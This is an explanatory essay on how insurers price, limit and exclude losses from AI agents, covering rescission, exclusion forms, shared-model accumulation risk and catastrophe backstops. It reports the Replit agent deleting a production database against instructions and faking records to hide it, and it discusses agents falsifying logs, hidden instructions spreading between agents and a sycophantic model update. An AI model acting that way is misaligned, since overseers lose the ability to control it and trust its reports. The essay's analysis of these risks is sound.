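Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers' profits depend on pricing risk accurately. Over many years, this should drive out insurers that charge too little. But claims over AI agents can take years to settle, and an insurer can sell many underpriced policies before then. An MGA has even more reason to keep the customer, since it earns commission on the sale and bears little of the later loss.

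### False answers and the Travelers case

If the applicant misrepresented something important, the insurer can dispute a claim and can also ask a court to rescind the policy, which cancels it from its first day.

Travelers, a large American insurer, did this in 2022 in a case against International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. When ICS applied for a cyber policy, its chief executive and the person responsible for its network security signed a statement that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrators' access. The policy began in April and had a $1 million limit, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). In May, ransomware hit ICS.

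Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers investigated and said ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall, not its server or any other system. Travelers denied the claim and sued in July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known. In August, the two sides agreed to rescind the policy, which left ICS without cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). Because they settled, no court ruled on whether ICS had misrepresented its security.

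Travelers had some warning, because ICS disclosed during the application that it had suffered an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, and said it had since improved its security. Travelers later said the attackers had used an administrator's username and password. Checking how administrators logged in would probably have revealed the missing protection before Travelers set a price.

Rescission lets an insurer avoid paying a claim, but it doesn't correct a premium that was too low. Suppose 100 companies say that an employee approves every large payment their agents make, and 20 of the answers are false. The expected loss per company is $6,000 a year with the approvals and $20,000 without them. If the insurer believes all 100 answers, it collects $600,000 to cover losses, but expected losses are $880,000. If it discovers the false answer in half of the claims from those 20 companies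 and rescinds their policies, it pays $680,000, which is still more than it collected. The other $200,000 falls on the companies or on the people their agents harmed. Rescission doesn't make the agents safer, and the insurer learns which answers were false only after a loss.

The remedy also requires a false statement by the policyholder. A company that tuned its agent to a known test can truthfully report that the agent passed. If an auditor was careless, the company may honestly believe the certificate. In both cases the insurer probably has to pay the claim, even though it based the premium on flawed evidence.

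## What do insurers do about failures that their evidence cannot show?

An insurer that can't estimate the chance or cost of a failure can still limit what it will pay. The contract can cap the payout, leave part of the loss with the policyholder or exclude the cause. Trout and colleagues describe low limits and exclusions as the two "blunt (but effective)" tools that insurers now use against accumulation risk.

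### What the terms do to a claim

The policyholder pays the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest, up to a limit for each claim and an aggregate limit for the policy period. A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss, such as $1 million for regulatory investigations within a $25 million policy. For a single loss:

Payout = the smaller of (loss − deductible) and the limit, but never less than zero

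Under coinsurance, the policyholder pays a fixed share of each loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* suggests matching coverage terms to the evidence a claim would produce. A change to a database leaves a clear record, so insurers can cover it on ordinary terms. Claims over a model's answers are harder to verify and may need coinsurance and a sublimit.

An agent can repeat one mistake many times, so the contract also has to define what counts as a single claim. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 customers the same bad advice and each loses $20,000. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $5 million limit per claim, with an aggregate limit of $25 million. The insurer pays $10 million if these are separate claims and $5 million if they count as one. With a $25,000 deductible, it would pay nothing for separate claims and $5 million for a combined one.

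Aggregation clauses determine whether related losses count as one or several, but they often do this badly. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts usually look at whether losses were close in time and place, which is little help with software. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies name the unifying cause, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset are a single loss.

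### What a $25 million limit hides

Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. The failure would cost $30 million for agent A and $3 billion for agent B. Both owners buy a policy with a $25 million limit and no deductible.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | $30 million | $3 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $300,000 | $30 million |
| Insurer's expected payout | $250,000 | $250,000 |
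| Expected loss above the limit | $50,000 | $29.75 million |

The insurer would charge both owners the same premium, although B's expected loss is 100 times as large. In general:

Expected payout = ∫ P(loss > x) dx, for x from zero to the limit

The insurer needs to know how likely the loss is to exceed each amount up to $25 million, but not how far above that the loss could go. It therefore has no financial reason to pay for a test that would tell A from B. It still has to estimate the 1%, because the limit doesn't protect it from misjudging how often losses occur.

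If B's owner has $100 million in assets, a failure would bankrupt it, and the people and companies harmed would bear the remaining $2.875 billion in losses. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because a court can't make it pay more than it has.

### Exclusions for generative AI

In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. The Insurance Services Office, a Verisk company that drafts standard policy wording, wrote them for general liability policies. These policies cover claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them and a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

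| Exclusion | Where an insurer can use it | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | All three kinds of injury or damage from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over any use, deployment or development of AI |

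Insurance Services Office's form CG 35 08, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The form makes no exception for a system that has passed an audit, so good technical evidence doesn't restore the cover. Trout and colleagues note that the definition doesn't distinguish systems that only return content from agents that act on it.

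The words "arising out of" could make an exclusion very broad. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If a crane injures a worker on a site where AI helped plan the schedule, the insurer and the builder could disagree about whether the exclusion applies. Leung and colleagues counted only three of their 55 threats as clearly excluded by the Verisk forms and 39 by Berkley's exclusion, but they expect the Verisk forms to exclude more in practice.

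For many business agents, the Berkley form matters more. If an agent misquotes a loan repayment, the loss is usually purely financial, and general liability policies rarely cover such losses. Professional liability policies often do, and they are among the policies Berkley's form changes. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the form applies to "any actual or alleged" use of AI, so an accusation could be enough to trigger it.

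It is unclear how many insurers use these forms. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own versions, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects wide adoption of the Verisk wording because insurers rely heavily on standard forms. But in July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. No court had yet interpreted the forms in a leading case.

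Lam defends exclusions by arguing that underwriters who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. But John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Companies that lose cover this way can try to buy replacement cover from specialists. Cowbell, for example, announced a separate liability policy for American businesses that use agents (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*).

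### Why testing agents one by one can't price a shared fault

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the foundation models that businesses use through an API, which connects their own software to the model. A fault in one of these models could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

A test of one agent estimates how often that agent fails, but not whether other agents will fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects one claim and has about a 0.3% chance of five or more. If all the failures come from one shared fault, it still expects one claim but has a 1% chance of 100. Tests of the individual agents could give the same results in both cases.

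The fault may also not exist yet when the tests take place. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it a week later after users complained that it reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues list other possible common causes:

- an outage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on
- a flaw in a popular application, such as one that could have exposed customer data through any agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce
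- hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another
- a court ruling that makes many companies liable for the same conduct
- feedback between agents, similar to the trading algorithms that have caused sudden market crashes

Some features of the market reduce the danger. Providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and they often fix flaws quickly. Many developers also keep a second provider as a backup. This works well in an outage, because everyone notices it, but not when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers.

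Leung and colleagues explain why insurers can't simply treat a model failure like a hurricane. A hurricane is an outside event whose wind speed insurers can relate to damage, but there is no comparable scale for a faulty model update.

### The risk that more policies don't remove

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for the shared part of the risk. Let q be the chance of a common failure in a year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches:

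q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a common failure − average loss otherwise)²

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a common failure that costs $1 million per policy, while the average loss in other years is $10,000. The expected loss per policy is:

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $10,000 = $19,900

The standard deviation of the average loss approaches:

√(0.01 × 0.99) × $990,000 ≈ $98,500

That is about five times the expected loss, however many policies the insurer sells. The table compares this with independent losses that have the same expected cost. It assumes that in other years each policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim.

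| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent failures | Standard deviation with the common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| 100 | $14,000 | $99,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,400 | $98,500 |

The first row is identical, so an underwriter who studies a single policy can't see the difference.

The common failure has a much larger effect on capital. An insurer that must survive a one-in-200-year loss has to prepare for an event with a 1% chance, so it would need about $980,000 of capital per policy on top of the expected loss. If investors want a 10% return, this adds $98,000 a year to a premium that would otherwise start from $19,900. With 1,000 independent policies, the insurer would need only about $12,000 of capital for each, which adds $1,200.

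If the underwriter put the chance of the common failure at 0.4% instead of 1%, the one-in-200 rule would no longer require any capital for it. No test of an individual agent can show which figure is right, so it depends on the underwriter's guess whether the insurer needs almost $1 million per policy or very little.

Contract terms can remove most of the problem for the insurer. A $100,000 sublimit on the common failure reduces the expected payout to $10,900 and the standard deviation to about $9,000. If the failure happened, however, every policyholder would bear $900,000 at the same time.

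### Can an insurer prove that a loss came from upstream?

A stricter solution is to exclude losses caused by the foundation model. Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable way to control accumulation risk today, and give outages, systemic defects and hallucinations as examples of what to exclude. But hallucination is one of the main risks that companies buy AI cover for, and much of it starts in the foundation model. A broadly worded exclusion could therefore remove much of the cover that the policy is meant to provide.

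An insurer needs good logs to apply even a narrow exclusion. If a lender's agent quotes a customer the wrong repayment, the claims adjuster needs the customer's question, the lender's instructions to the model, the model version, the documents the agent retrieved and the calls it made to other software. If the agent retrieved an old balance, the lender's data caused the error. If it retrieved the right balance but stated a different one, the model is the more likely cause.

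Instructions can blur the distinction. Suppose the adjuster reruns the question 100 times on the model alone and gets 3 wrong answers, then reruns it 100 times with the lender's instructions added and gets 30. The lender may have told the agent always to give a figure, even when unsure. The model made the error even without the instructions, but they made it ten times as common. Trout and colleagues also recommend checking any data the company used to train the model further. Sometimes the evidence is outside the company, as when an agent followed hidden instructions on a web page that has since changed.

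American courts normally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so an insurer without logs may have to pay for a loss it meant to exclude. Insurers can make adequate logs a condition of cover, but Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation.

An insurer could instead exclude only failures that affect many of a provider's customers at once. The adjuster would then compare claims across companies rather than search for the cause of each one. This would keep cover for isolated hallucinations but remove it for the shared losses that the insurer can't spread.

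### Is an agent's deception an accident?

Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after its user told it to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. If a person had done this, an insurer might call it sabotage and fraud. Trout and colleagues classify the incident as an alignment failure, in the same category as scheming, and count deleted codebases among the ordinary losses that AI insurance should handle.

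Liability policies typically cover accidents and exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. An agent isn't a legal person, so the intent that matters is probably the intent of the company's managers and staff. If they told the agent not to change the database, they have a strong argument that the deletion was an accident from their point of view. The agent's apparent purpose would then not matter, even if its written reasoning made the deletion look deliberate.

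The argument is weaker if the company knew about the failure. Suppose a test before launch showed the agent falsifying records in three of 500 tasks, and the company launched it anyway. An insurer could argue that the company expected the harm, or that it should have disclosed the result when it applied for coverage. Leung and colleagues raise a related doubt about agents that can access private data, read untrusted material and communicate externally. A theft from such an agent depends partly on a design the company chose, so it isn't purely chance.

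Companies might avoid testing their agents for deception if an insurer could use the report against them. A policy could reduce this problem by covering acts an agent commits against its instructions, unless a named manager knew of the behaviour and did nothing.

The Verisk exclusions contain no test of intent, so they apply to both accidents and deliberate acts if the injury or damage arose out of generative AI. Specialist policies instead cover some AI failures. Armilla's covers incorrect decisions and improper use of tools, which could include a deceptive act, but no public ruling has tested such wording.

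In these disputes, an adjuster needs logs that show the cause, which instructions and permissions applied, whether anyone approved the action, and when managers first learned of similar behaviour. An agent that fakes business records might also fake its own log, so the company should store a copy where the agent can't change it.

### Proposals for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues expect that private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe at the low end, costing tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them. Larger catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, would need other sources of money, and the paper discusses several that could be combined in layers.

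A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own. If the frontier AI companies formed one, they would insure each other, so each would lose money from another's accident and have a reason to demand better safety. They could also share the cost of safety research that no single company wants to fund. American nuclear operators already have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who earn high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a defined disaster happens. They provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, partly because the full amount has to sit in a trust. Investors would also know much less about the risk than the AI companies do. Leung and colleagues add that there is no agreed trigger for payment. A bond that paid out only after a 12-hour outage, for example, would pay nothing if a model stayed online and gave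 harmful advice.

A government backstop would pay for losses above what the industry can cover. It would follow the Price-Anderson Act for American nuclear power, under which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government pays last. Trout and colleagues argue that governments already carry this risk, because they can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. By committing in advance, a government could charge premiums and require safety measures in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private tester could produce.

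Leung and colleagues expect mutual pools to form before catastrophe bonds. They expect a government backstop to come last because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act.

Cover without evidence may encourage the risks it pays for. Trout accepts that this moral hazard grows with the policy limit, and argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's loss prevention outweighs it. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year to halve a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss. The precaution would be worth $5 million a year to society.

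| Developer's position | What the precaution saves it per year | Does it pay $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $1 billion or more in assets | $5 million | Yes |
| No insurance, $200 million in assets | $1 million | No |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover at a premium that reflects the precaution | $5 million | Yes |

If the premium is fixed, insurance makes the rich developer less careful. It makes the poorer developer more careful if the insurer can verify and reward the precaution. A $25 million limit is too low to have that second effect, because halving the chance of the loss would save the insurer only $125,000 a year.

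Trout therefore favours requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual with the expertise to inspect them. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since it would only be insuring itself. The same concern applies to a government backstop. The American one for terrorism insurance brought insurers back to the market after the attacks of September 2001, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, the nuclear industry has to pay its $13 billion share before the government pays anything.
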